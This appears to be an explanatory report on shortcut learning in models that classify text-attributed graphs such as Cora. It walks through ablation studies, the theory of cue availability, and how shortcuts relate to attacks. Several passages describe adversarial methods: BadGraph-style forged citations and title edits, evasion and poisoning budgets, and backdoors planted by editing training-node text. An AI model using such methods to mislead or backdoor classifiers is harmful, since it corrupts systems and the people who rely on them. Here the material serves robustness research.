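# Shortcut learning in models that combine text and graph structure, and how it makes them vulnerable to attack

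## What are models of text and links, and what counts as a shortcut?

A text-attributed graph is a network in which each node has text attached to it. The standard example is a citation network, where each node is a paper, its text is the title and abstract, and a link joins two papers when one cites the other. Other examples are networks of products that people buy together, with product descriptions as the text, and social networks, with user profiles as the text. The usual task is node classification, in which a model receives the network, the texts and the correct categories of some nodes, and predicts the categories of the rest.

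Much of the research uses a small citation network called Cora, which has 2,708 papers joined by 5,429 citation links (Kipf and Welling, 2016, *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*). All the papers are about machine learning, and *Graph Signal Processing -- Part III* (2020) lists their seven fields: case-based methods, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory. Kipf and Welling gave their model the words and links of every paper, but the correct field for only 20 papers in each of the seven. Researchers also use much bigger graphs. According to *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on these models, OGBN-Arxiv has 169,343 papers in 40 subject areas and OGBN-Products has about 2.4 million products.

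One example is the Cora paper "A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation" (blind separation means recovering individual signals, such as two voices, from a mixed recording). *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this paper to demonstrate its attack method, BadGraph. The paper's neighbours in the network all deal with unsupervised learning, and one is also about blind separation. Suppose that the paper's correct field is neural networks, and that both its title and its neighbours are evidence for that.

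On Cora, a paper's text is a good guide to its field, and text and links together are a better one. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on weighted word counts and got 71.6% of the test papers right in a setting with few labelled papers. The same kind of classifier reached 81.4% when it also used the averaged word counts of linked papers. Links help because papers mostly cite work in their own field. This is an example of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class or have similar features. But linked nodes are not always alike, and Kipf and Welling warned that earlier methods could suffer from assuming that they are.

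### How the models combine text and links

A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node by a list of numbers, a vector, and repeatedly combines that vector with the vectors of the node's neighbours. Researchers call this message passing. For the blind-separation paper, one round goes as follows. The model takes the paper's current vector and the vectors of all the papers linked to it, and averages them number by number. It multiplies the average by a matrix of weights that it learned in training. Finally it applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the result is the paper's new vector. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, give a formula for this kind of averaging. With the mean written out, it is:

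$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{(k)} \cdot \frac{1}{|N(v)|+1}\sum_{u \,\in\, N(v)\cup\{v\}} h_u^{(k-1)}\right)$$

$v$ is the node, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours and $|N(v)|$ is their number. The vector $h_u^{(k-1)}$ represents node $u$ after the previous round, $W^{(k)}$ is the weight matrix and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. Before the first round, each vector holds the features of the node's own text. Each round updates all nodes at once, so after two rounds a paper's vector also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. A last step turns the vector into a probability for each field.

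Under this formula, a paper with four links, about the average in Cora, contributes only a fifth of its own average in the first round. An attacker who replaces one of its four neighbours with a paper from another field therefore changes a fifth of the average, the same share as by rewriting the paper's own text. Other GNNs weight the node and its neighbours differently. The main version of Hamilton and colleagues' method keeps the node's own vector separate and joins it to the average of the neighbours. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each neighbour's contribution according to how many links each of the two nodes has.

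A GNN needs text as numbers. The oldest way is to use word counts, or just a record of which words occur. In the classic version of Cora, each paper has 1,433 entries, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. In an LLM-enhanced GNN, the GNN still makes the prediction, but its features come from a language model. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes two ways to do this. A language model can encode the node's text directly as a vector, or a large language model (LLM) can first write additional text about the node, which a second language model then encodes together with the original.

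In a GraphLLM, the language model itself makes the prediction. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* (2023) was early to distinguish this use of LLMs, as "predictors", from their use as "enhancers". In a survey of graph foundation models, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a third family, in which a graph model and a language model are trained together.

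A language model takes a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary, so the designer of a GraphLLM has to fit the links into that sequence. One way is to describe them in words. The template for Cora in *PromptGNN-sim* (2026) has slots for the paper's abstract, title and key references, its number of links, its main neighbours and the keywords they share, and ends with a question about which field the paper belongs to. *GraphInfer-Bench* (2026) gives GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 a plainer format, a numbered list of nodes followed by a list of links.

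The other solution is to compress the graph into graph tokens. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. An encoder, often a GNN, turns the texts and links into vectors, and a learned projector converts these into the numerical format that the language model uses for its tokens. The resulting graph tokens replace a placeholder in an ordinary sentence that asks which category the paper in this citation graph belongs to. Graph tokens don't correspond to words in the vocabulary, so a person inspecting the prompt can't tell what they represent and wouldn't see a false citation that would be readable in a text prompt.

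### How attackers change the data

An evasion attack changes the input to a model that has already been trained. Someone might add a false citation to the blind-separation paper, or alter its title, so that the model assigns it to the wrong field. A poisoning attack changes the training data. An attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing only the text of training nodes, not their links.

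Attackers often cannot inspect the model they want to fool. They can instead design their edits on a surrogate, a stand-in model they have full access to, and hope the same edits work on the target. In ZeroGAR, Zhang and colleagues used a GCN with language-model features as the surrogate, then tested the edits on 13 other models.

The perturbation budget limits how many links, words or nodes an attacker may change. For links, ZeroGAR states it as

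$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A' - A\rVert_0 \le \Delta$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and $A'$ is the same table after the attack. The expression between the double bars counts the entries that differ. The factor of one half is there because each link appears in the table twice. On Cora, the benchmark allows one, three or five changed links for each target node. Its text attacks have a different kind of limit: they replace the texts of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes. There is no obvious exchange rate between a link and a rewritten abstract, so a finding that text attacks do more harm than link attacks, or the reverse, depends partly on the budgets that the researchers chose.

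Papers often report the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost under attack divided by the accuracy on clean data. A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 25%. This measure makes models with different clean accuracies easier to compare, but it can exaggerate the damage to a weak model.

### What shortcut learning means

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped a range of known failures under the name "shortcut learning". Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grassland but fails when the cow stands on a beach. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so detecting grass was enough to get the right answer.

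This definition of a shortcut depends on which data a decision rule works on. Some rules fail on the training data itself. Others work there but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. In a small demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes changed places, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned their positions instead of the shapes themselves.

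A high score on an ordinary test set therefore can't show whether a model has learned a shortcut. The definition also depends on a human judgement about which rule was intended, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge.

The same thing could happen on Cora. A model might learn to answer "genetic algorithms" whenever a title contains the word "genetic". That would work for most such papers but fail for one that applies neural networks to genetic data. Another model might ignore the text and copy the most common field among a paper's neighbours, which fails for any paper that cites mainly outside its own field. This second case is less clear-cut than the cow example, because citations are real evidence of a paper's topic and it is reasonable to use them. The rule becomes a shortcut when the model uses it instead of text that would have corrected it.

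### A rule in the model or a change to the input

The BadGraph paper uses "shortcut" differently, for a link the attacker adds (a structural shortcut) or a title the attacker alters (a textual shortcut). The attacker picks a paper from a distant field, which Chen and colleagues call the influencer and this report calls the anchor node. In their case study, the anchor is "Type Inheritance in Strongly Typed Genetic Programming". The attacker removes the blind-separation paper's link to its most relevant neighbour, links the paper to the anchor, and adds a keyword from the anchor's field to the paper's title.

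Both of these are edits to the data, and they exist whether or not anyone trains a model on Cora. The star-and-moon rule exists only inside a trained network, so it needs a separate name. A learned shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an easy cue. It works on the usual data but fails when the cue no longer goes with the right answer. A constructed shortcut is a false cue that an attacker adds to the input. Matched edits change both a node's text and its links to suggest the same wrong class.

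An attacker can succeed with a constructed shortcut even against a model that has learned no shortcut. Suppose a simplified Cora has two equally common fields, neural networks and genetic algorithms, and 80% of each paper's links lead to papers in its own field. A link to a neural-network paper then multiplies the odds in favour of neural networks by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a link to a genetic-algorithms paper divides them by 4. Suppose also that the blind-separation paper's title is nine times as likely for a neural-network paper as for a genetic-algorithms paper, and that both of its links are to neural-network papers. If the title and links are independent given the field, Bayes' rule puts the odds at 9 × 4 × 4, or 144 to 1, in favour of the correct field.

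Now the attacker replaces one link with a link to a genetic-algorithms paper and rewrites the title so that it favours that field by nine to one. The table gives the odds for the correct field after each edit for three classifiers: the one just described, one that uses only the title, and one that uses only the links.

| State of the paper | Title and links | Title only | Links only |
|---|---|---|---|
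| Untouched | 144 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| One link swapped | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Title rewritten | 16 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 16 to 1 |
| Both edits | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 |

The classifier in the first column weighs every clue correctly, and under these assumptions no rule could do better on real papers. The two edits together still lead it to the wrong answer with 90% confidence, because they falsify the evidence it uses. The title-only classifier is easier to attack, since the new title alone is enough to fool it. Changing the title has no effect on the links-only classifier, but a single false link reduces it to a 50/50 guess.

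Geirhos and colleagues say that a test of this kind should have a well-defined intended answer, and they treat a successful attack as a sign of "something akin to shortcut learning" only where it leaves the meaning of the input unchanged. Changing a title so that it mentions genetic programming may not meet that condition. On their account, then, a rule that fails on forged papers is not necessarily a shortcut, although one could argue that it fits the definition above because forged papers also differ systematically from the training data. They conclude that adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to err, are "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning.

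Chen and colleagues use cross-modal shortcuts, meaning false cues in text and links that share an anchor, to explain both why BadGraph works and why it is hard to notice. For learned shortcuts, these two claims need separate tests. If shortcut use explains why attacks succeed, models that lean on text should fail mainly when someone edits the text, models that lean on links should fail mainly when someone edits the links, and models that use both well should be harder to fool. If it also explains why attacks are hard to notice, human readers and automatic detectors should tend to miss the edits that exploit the cue a model relies on.

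## Do models given both text and links learn to use both?

To predict which edit will fool a model, researchers need to know whether it relies on text, links or both before it is attacked. They measure this on clean data in two ways. They can compare a model trained on both sources with one trained on text alone and one trained on links alone. Or they can remove or shuffle the text or links in a single trained model's input and record how much accuracy it loses.

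Comparing models trained on different inputs shows which inputs the dataset requires. If a text-only model matches one given both text and links, the links are not needed to score well on that dataset, but the full model may still use them. Removing or shuffling one of the full model's inputs tests whether it relies on that input.

The simplified Cora from the previous section shows how much the answers can differ. It has two equally common fields, and 80% of links lead to papers in the same field. Suppose every paper has two links and a title that favours one field by nine to one, so that 90% of titles point to the right field. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that weighs all this evidence correctly.

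| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real title, real links | 92.8% |
| Real title, no links | 90% |
| No title, real links | 80% |
| Real title, shuffled links | 70% |
| Shuffled title, real links | 80% |

With both sources, the classifier follows the title unless both links point to the other field. Its accuracy is 92.8%, because it is right when the title is right and at least one link agrees (0.9 × 0.96), or when the title is wrong and both links are right (0.1 × 0.64). Removing the title lowers accuracy by 12.8 points and removing the links lowers it by only 2.8, which makes the title look more important. Shuffling makes the links look more important. Accuracy falls by 12.8 points when the titles are shuffled, but by 22.8 points, to 70%, when the links are, because the classifier still uses the links after they have become noise.

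If removing a source doesn't lower accuracy, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores it. The classifier in the earlier example used both the title and the links of the blind-separation paper, but it would have given the same answer with only one of them. Tracking the predicted probability as well as the accuracy would reveal this. A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. A neural network trained only on papers with abstracts may fail on a paper without one simply because the input is unfamiliar.

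When adding a GNN to a language model improves results, the links may not be the reason, because the GNN also adds trainable layers. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, split a GNN into its message passing and its ordinary layers and attached each part separately to frozen language models. On eight linguistic tasks, the ordinary layers accounted for most of the improvement, and message passing alone often made results worse. Their graphs were the grammatical structures of sentences, so the result may not carry over to citation networks, but a fair text-only model still needs the same extra layers as the full one.

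### Datasets where one source seems to be enough

Petkar, K and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, compared models in this way on six common datasets. They trained two GraphLLMs, TEA-GLM and GraphToken, which place graph tokens from a GNN encoder alongside the node's text. For the text-only version they used soft prompting, which replaces the graph tokens with trainable vectors that are the same for every node. The language model and the text stay the same, and the links disappear. They also trained three ordinary GNNs. These are their results with Llama3-8B as the language model:

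| Dataset | Text only | GraphToken | Best GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 74.3% | 76.1% | 93.9% |
| Photo | 74.9% | 76.6% | 96.5% |
| History | 85.0% | 85.9% | 83.2% |
| Arxiv | 76.0% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| Cora | 28.7% | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| CiteSeer | 18.2% | 53.2% | 72.3% |

Petkar and colleagues classify the first four datasets as text-sufficient (their term is "semantically-sufficient") because removing the graph tokens lowers performance by at most two points. They classify Cora and CiteSeer as structure-sufficient because the text-only model fails on them while the GNNs do well.

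The text-sufficient label applies only relative to the GraphLLMs tested. The best GNN beat the best language model by about 18 points on Computers and 20 on Photo, so giving a soft-prompted model the text is far from enough to reach the best available accuracy. Some of that gap may come from differences in training, since the GNNs trained for up to 1,000 epochs on those two datasets and the language models trained for one.

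The structure-sufficient label is harder to defend. Petkar and colleagues say their GNNs rely only on the graph's structure, but the formulas in their appendix start from each node's features, which in these datasets normally come from its text. A links-only model would need features that contain no information about the node, or it could copy the most common known category among the node's neighbours.

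The text-only score of 28.7% on Cora is also suspiciously low. Podstawski's word-count classifier got 71.6% with few labelled papers. In their study of graph tokens, Zhang and colleagues got 67.2% from GPT-3.5 without training it on Cora or including information about neighbours in the prompt. Petkar and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the name of the right category, so some of the failures could be badly formatted answers. It seems more likely that this baseline learned poorly from one pass through a small dataset than that Cora's abstracts are nearly useless.

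In a second experiment, Petkar and colleagues tested what the language model contributes on these two datasets. They froze the trained GraphLLMs and trained a linear classifier on the graph tokens. The classifier was nearly as accurate as the complete system, and the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.96 across models and datasets. So the language model adds little to what the graph tokens contain. But the tokens mix text with links, and the experiment can't separate the two.

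Because these datasets don't force a model to combine text and links, Petkar and colleagues built CLEGR, a benchmark designed to require both. It has about 54,000 questions on 1,000 invented subway networks. Some ask for a single fact, such as the music at a station. Others require following links, for example to find the shortest route that uses only air-conditioned lines. Graph tokens still helped little. On a variant about computer networks, a GraphLLM answered 52.3% of the reasoning questions correctly and the soft-prompted model 48.2%. However, every prompt also listed all the nodes and links in words, so the soft-prompted model could read the links too. The results therefore show that graph tokens add little to a written description of the graph, but not that the models ignore links.

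### Neighbours without their arrangement

Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, tested whether a language model benefits from being given the arrangement of a node's neighbourhood. They started from LLaGA, a GraphLLM that turns a node and its surroundings into a sequence of vectors. Its standard template lays the neighbours out as a fixed tree and adds numbers that encode each one's position. They replaced this template with either an unordered random sample of the direct neighbours or the node alone.

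They describe both replacements as free of structure. But the links still decide which neighbours appear in the sample, so only the version with the node alone is a text-only test. These are the accuracies with Vicuna-7B as the language model:

| Dataset | Arranged neighbours | Unordered neighbours | Node alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.1% | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| PubMed | 92.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
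| Products | 83.5% | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Arxiv | 75.7% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| School | 66.4% | 82.0% | 91.1% |

On Cora and Products, adding the neighbours to the text raises the score by three or four points, and adding their arrangement gives no further gain. The text-only score of 85.4% on Cora is almost three times what Petkar and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues trained on 80% of the papers and made five passes through them, which probably explains much of the difference. Whether Cora counts as text-sufficient or structure-sufficient therefore depends a good deal on how well the text-only model is trained.

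On School, unlike the other datasets, the node alone gives the best result, and each addition makes it worse. The dataset consists of 872 web pages from four American universities, joined by hyperlinks, and the task is to classify each page as being about students, faculty, staff, courses or projects. Linked pages often belong to different categories, as when a course page links to its lecturer's page.

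The harm from the arrangement persists with other language models. On School, Llama2-7B scored 70.98% with the arranged template and 92.09% with unordered neighbours, and Llama2-13B scored 69.30% and 89.45%. The gap of about 20 points measures the harm from the tree and its position numbers, not from having links at all. Its exact size is uncertain because the test set is a fifth of School, only about 174 pages, and each figure averages three runs. With Vicuna, the accuracy for unordered neighbours had a standard deviation of 12.8 points between runs.

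Xu and colleagues tested whether structure matters more when text is sparse by cutting each node's text down to its title. On Cora, the arranged template then scored 84.0% and the unordered one 82.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On School, the arranged template scored 57.0% and the unordered one 73.6%. They conclude that structure adds little even to sparse text. But they compared only the two templates that include neighbours. Without results for the title alone, the experiment does not show whether links make up for missing text.

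### Available information that a model does not use

The comparisons so far concern datasets and templates more than how trained models behave. Zhang and colleagues tested published GraphLLMs, unmodified, by corrupting the links around each test node. On PubMed, GraphGPT and TEA-GLM, which receive the node's own text as well as graph tokens, lost less than half a point, while LLaGA, which receives only graph tokens, lost about 32 points.

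LLaGA's graph tokens, at least, contained usable information about links. A GNN trained on those tokens to predict which nodes share a link did about as well as one trained on the encoder's original output. Zhang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a language model gives each part of its input, and found that both LLaGA and GraphGPT gave the graph tokens a substantial share in early, middle and late layers. GraphGPT's predictions still hardly depended on the links. A model's input can therefore contain information about links, and the model can attend to it, without the links having much effect on its predictions.

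LLaGA depends on its graph tokens, but the instruction seems to have little effect on its answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a sentence about ducks planning a concert, LLaGA still named a category about 97% of the time. When asked for the least likely category, it usually still gave the most likely one. This suggests that it learned a fixed mapping from graph tokens to category names.

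Petkar and colleagues also compared the language model's internal activity over the graph tokens with its activity over the soft prompts, which contain no graph. On the text-sufficient datasets the two were very similar in all layers, while on Cora and CiteSeer they differed in the middle layers. This fits the idea that a GraphLLM makes little use of its graph tokens when the text is sufficient.

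Two trained versions of the same system can differ in how much they use the graph. The published version of TEA-GLM that Zhang and colleagues tested hardly reacted to false links. When Petkar and colleagues trained TEA-GLM on Cora, it scored 82.3%, far above their text-only model, so it must have drawn heavily on its graph tokens. A verdict on TEA-GLM in general would be misleading, because a model's reliance on the graph depends on the data it was trained on.

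Language models can also be made to use the graph. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) builds the links into a language model's attention mechanism, adding 0.015% more parameters. In a test that hides one fact in a large graph, this model's accuracy stayed flat as the input grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, while the accuracy of the same language model trained on a plain text description collapsed. The model with links built in also matched or beat specialised models on benchmarks of text-attributed graphs, but a model could match them there without using the links much, for the reasons above.

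### GNNs that use links they should ignore

Before most of the work on GraphLLMs, Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite failure in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*. They asked whether a GNN learns to ignore links that carry no information. They used a type of GNN that has one weight matrix for a node's own vector and another for the sum of its neighbours' vectors, so the model can always ignore the links by setting the neighbour matrix to zero. Kipf and Welling's GCN can't ignore links this way because it uses the same weights for a node and its neighbours.

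In one synthetic task, the correct label of a whole graph depends only on the sum of its node features, and the links are random. A GNN scored 94.5% when trained with the random links and 97.5% when trained with every link removed. On Enzymes, a dataset of real molecules, the same type of GNN scored 58.2% with links, while a model without them scored 64.2%. A lack of capacity can't explain the gap, because the GNN could have represented the link-free solution.

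A simplified version of the GNN shows what goes wrong. With a single linear layer, its score for a graph is

$$f(G) = \sum_i \left(w_1 + \deg(i)\, w_2\right) \cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$, $\deg(i)$ is its number of links, $w_1$ weights a node's own features and $w_2$ weights the features it receives from neighbours. The links matter only because nodes with more of them count for more. Suppose that every node in the training graphs has exactly $r$ links. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that training by gradient descent then leads to $w_2 = r\,w_1$, so the score becomes

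$$f(G) = \sum_i \left(1 + r\deg(i)\right) w_1 \cdot x_i$$

With $r = 5$, every node in training counts 26 times. Because all nodes count equally, the model's answers are correct and the training data doesn't reveal a problem. But in a star of 20 nodes, where one centre links to all the others, the centre counts 96 times and each of the others 6 times, although the correct label still depends on a plain sum. In their experiment, a GNN trained on graphs with five links per node scored 100% on graphs with ten or fifteen links per node and 75.9% on stars.

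More generally, they proved that a linear GNN can be trained on unlimited data from one graph distribution and still get at least a quarter of cases wrong on another, even when the right answer never depends on the links.

Most of this evidence comes from classifying whole graphs, although Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report similar trends for node classification. Xu and colleagues found something comparable in GraphToken, a GraphLLM. When they replaced its GNN with ordinary layers that ignore links, accuracy on School rose from 65–70%, depending on the GNN, to 90%. On Cora, accuracy was about the same as with a GCN.

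Later papers support the basic finding for several datasets. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field's benchmarks by Bechler-Speicher and a larger group, replaced the real links with a fixed, regular pattern unrelated to the task. The pattern matched or beat the real graph in five of nine experiments. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) found that random links gave better results than the real ones on two datasets, and that using no links worked better on Enzymes.

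The real links may still be useful even when a GNN does better without them. On Proteins, another molecular dataset, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues got 73.1% with the original graph and 74.1% with none, but 75.5% after adding links that gave nodes more similar numbers of neighbours. The GNN could still tell the original links from the added ones, so the original graph probably contained useful information that the GNN had failed to extract.

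GNNs do not always over-use the graph either. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) removed and added random links in graphs meant to supply background knowledge, and found that accuracy barely moved or changed erratically, which suggests that these GNNs made little use of the graph.

### When reliance deserves to be called a shortcut

A model that relies mostly on one source may be right to do so if that source is more informative. This seems true of PubMed, where Xu and colleagues found that unordered neighbours added nothing to the text, so a model that ignores them loses nothing on ordinary data. Links can also be the more informative source. In *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026), a GNN scored 0.983 on a synthetic dataset where a model without links scored 0.752, so a model should rely on links there. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026)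 concludes that the value of a graph network varies sharply and predictably between domains. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) recommends measuring what the links add before using message passing.

So a model that relies mostly on text or mostly on links is not necessarily faulty. That reliance is a shortcut only if the neglected source contains evidence that would correct some of the model's mistakes and the favoured cue fails on data where the intended rule still works.

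In the simplified Cora, a classifier that reads only titles meets both conditions. It scores 90%, while the best possible score is 92.8%, and variation between training runs could easily hide this difference. If titles stopped being informative, its accuracy would fall to 50%, while the classifier that also uses links would still score 80%.

Cases where the text and links disagree provide a more direct check. In the simplified Cora, the title contradicts both links for 10% of papers, and the links are right in 64% of those cases. A model that follows the title every time is using a shortcut, however good its overall score. The overall accuracies that Petkar and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compare cannot show whether their models do this, because such conflicts are rare and a model's gains and losses on them partly cancel out.

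By this standard, the random-links experiment and the results on School show ordinary overfitting, because the models already do worse on new examples from the same source. The GNN that does perfectly on regular graphs but fails on stars has learned a shortcut. For GraphGPT and TEA-GLM on PubMed, the results on clean data are not enough to decide whether the models have learned one. Their reliance on text looks reasonable as long as the text is accurate, but it becomes a shortcut if they keep following a misleading abstract when the links would have given the right answer.

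## Why does training settle on the cheaper cue?

A model may use one cue far more than another even when both predict the label equally well in the training data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by separating a cue's predictivity, which is how often it points to the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. A cue is more available if it fills much of the input, varies over a wide range, or is simple enough for a single linear layer to read. In Cora, a linear layer can read the word "genetic" in a title. Whether a paper's citations contradict its title is harder to extract, because the model has to compare two sources.

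### Two perfect cues, used unequally

Suppose that Cora has only two fields, and let $y$ be +1 for papers in one and −1 for papers in the other. A linear model receives two numbers for each paper, $3y$ from its text and $y$ from its links. Either number reveals the field every time, so the cues are equally predictive, but the text cue is three times as large. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

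$$s = w_T \cdot 3y + w_L \cdot y$$

The sign of the score $s$ is the model's answer. The margin, $m = ys = 3w_T + w_L$, is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, changes them at each step by

$$\Delta w_T = \frac{3\eta}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \Delta w_L = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{m}}$$

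where $\eta$ is the step size. The steps get smaller as the margin grows, but the text weight always gains three times as much as the link weight. A weight three times as large then multiplies a number three times as large, so text supplies nine tenths of the score. The table shows what happens to the margin when an attacker reverses a cue, with the weights at 0.3 and 0.1.

| State of the paper | From text | From links | Margin | Answer |
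|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Right |
| Links forged | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | Right |
| Text forged | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | Wrong |
| Both forged | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 | Wrong |

A balanced model is possible with weights of 1/6 for text and 1/2 for links. Each source then supplies half the score, the margin on real papers is still 1, and forging either source alone produces only a tie. This model fits the training data as well as the lopsided one, but gradient descent doesn't find it. Starting from zero, gradient descent converges to the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that give a margin of 1. The lopsided model is "cheaper" in the sense that its sum of squares is 0.10, compared with 0.28 for the balanced model.

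The text cue also slows the learning of the link cue. A model with only the links would need a link weight of about 2.9 to reach the margin for 95% confidence, which is also about 2.9. When the text is available too, the link weight is only 0.29 at that margin, and later training steps are tiny because the loss is already low.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found a similar effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and named it "gradient starvation". *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for two coupled cues in very wide networks, which train almost like linear models. In this setting, strengthening the stronger cue lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a small experiment with points in a plane, shifting the training points slightly allowed a straight line to separate the two classes. The network then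 used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one, and longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

### When the cheap cue is also less reliable

In the example, relying on text does no harm until someone forges it. A cue that is easier to learn but less predictive is more worrying. Hermann and colleagues built datasets with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a less predictive shortcut cue that was up to 64 times as large. They measured bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier. Neural networks were clearly biased even when the shortcut was right only 85% of the time, and deeper networks were more biased.

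Linear models showed little bias in these tests. Both cues were noisy, so the classes overlapped and a single set of weights minimized the logistic loss. A linear model can reach that minimum by giving the larger cue a smaller weight. In the two-cue example the classes don't overlap, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the sizes of the cues determine the direction of growth.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that very wide linear networks have no availability bias. This is consistent with the example because they measure bias by how much the pattern of a network's predictions changes when one cue is rescaled. In their linear case, rescaling changes only the overall size of the score, so the measured bias is zero, even though their linear predictor gives the same 3 to 1 weights when applied to the example. For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero,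 they prove a bias towards the more available of two equally predictive cues. That proof assumes little noise and approximates the network's behaviour, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

Even a linear model may rely on a shortcut when a perfect cue is available, if there are enough irrelevant inputs. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large but agreed with the label only 90% of the time. The rest were noise. The model fitted all the training examples but scored below 40% on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and the noise inputs to memorise the exceptions.

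Puli and colleagues prove that this combination can need smaller weights than the perfect cue does, provided that exceptions are rare, noise inputs are numerous and the shortcut is large enough. They propose a loss that discourages very large margins. A model that uses a shortcut has larger margins on the examples where the shortcut is right, so pushing all margins towards the same value reduces its reliance on the shortcut. The loss would not help in the two-cue example, where every paper already has the same margin.

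Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins are not the only cause. The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns in the output that the network learns independently, and those with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. Lim and colleagues study linear networks on data that fall into clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue for cluster $k$ and the size of its weight after training with squared error are

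$$\lambda_k = V + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{V + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 90% and 10% of the data, centres of length 1 and a variance of 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.2, so the network learns the large cluster's pattern five times as fast. The final weights are 0.9 and 0.5. If the variance is only 0.001, both final weights are about 0.99. A head start in training therefore becomes a lasting preference only if the examples within a cluster vary enough.

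Lim and colleagues also prove that a very strong penalty on output size, one form of margin control, gives the same decision boundary as squared error, and that boundary still favours the shortcut. Their evidence from real images is weaker. Shortcut labels matched the top eigenfunctions of an image classifier better than the true labels did, but they had chosen those shortcut labels by looking at the classifier's predictions.

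A cue can also be easy to learn because it is simple. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study examples made of many inputs, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ (the XOR rule), so neither input predicts the label on its own. The shortcut is a third input that usually equals the label. They analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on small batches of fresh examples.

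At first, the shortcut and the XOR rule grow exponentially at similar rates. But the shortcut has a large head start, because a single input already correlates with the label. Once the shortcut gives large margins on most examples, those examples produce hardly any gradient and the XOR rule almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

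The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised analysis of a single unit. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network learned the shortcut first. The shortcut stayed dominant when 10% of examples were exceptions, but with enough exceptions the network eventually learned XOR too, while keeping the shortcut in separate units.

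### Models with several kinds of input

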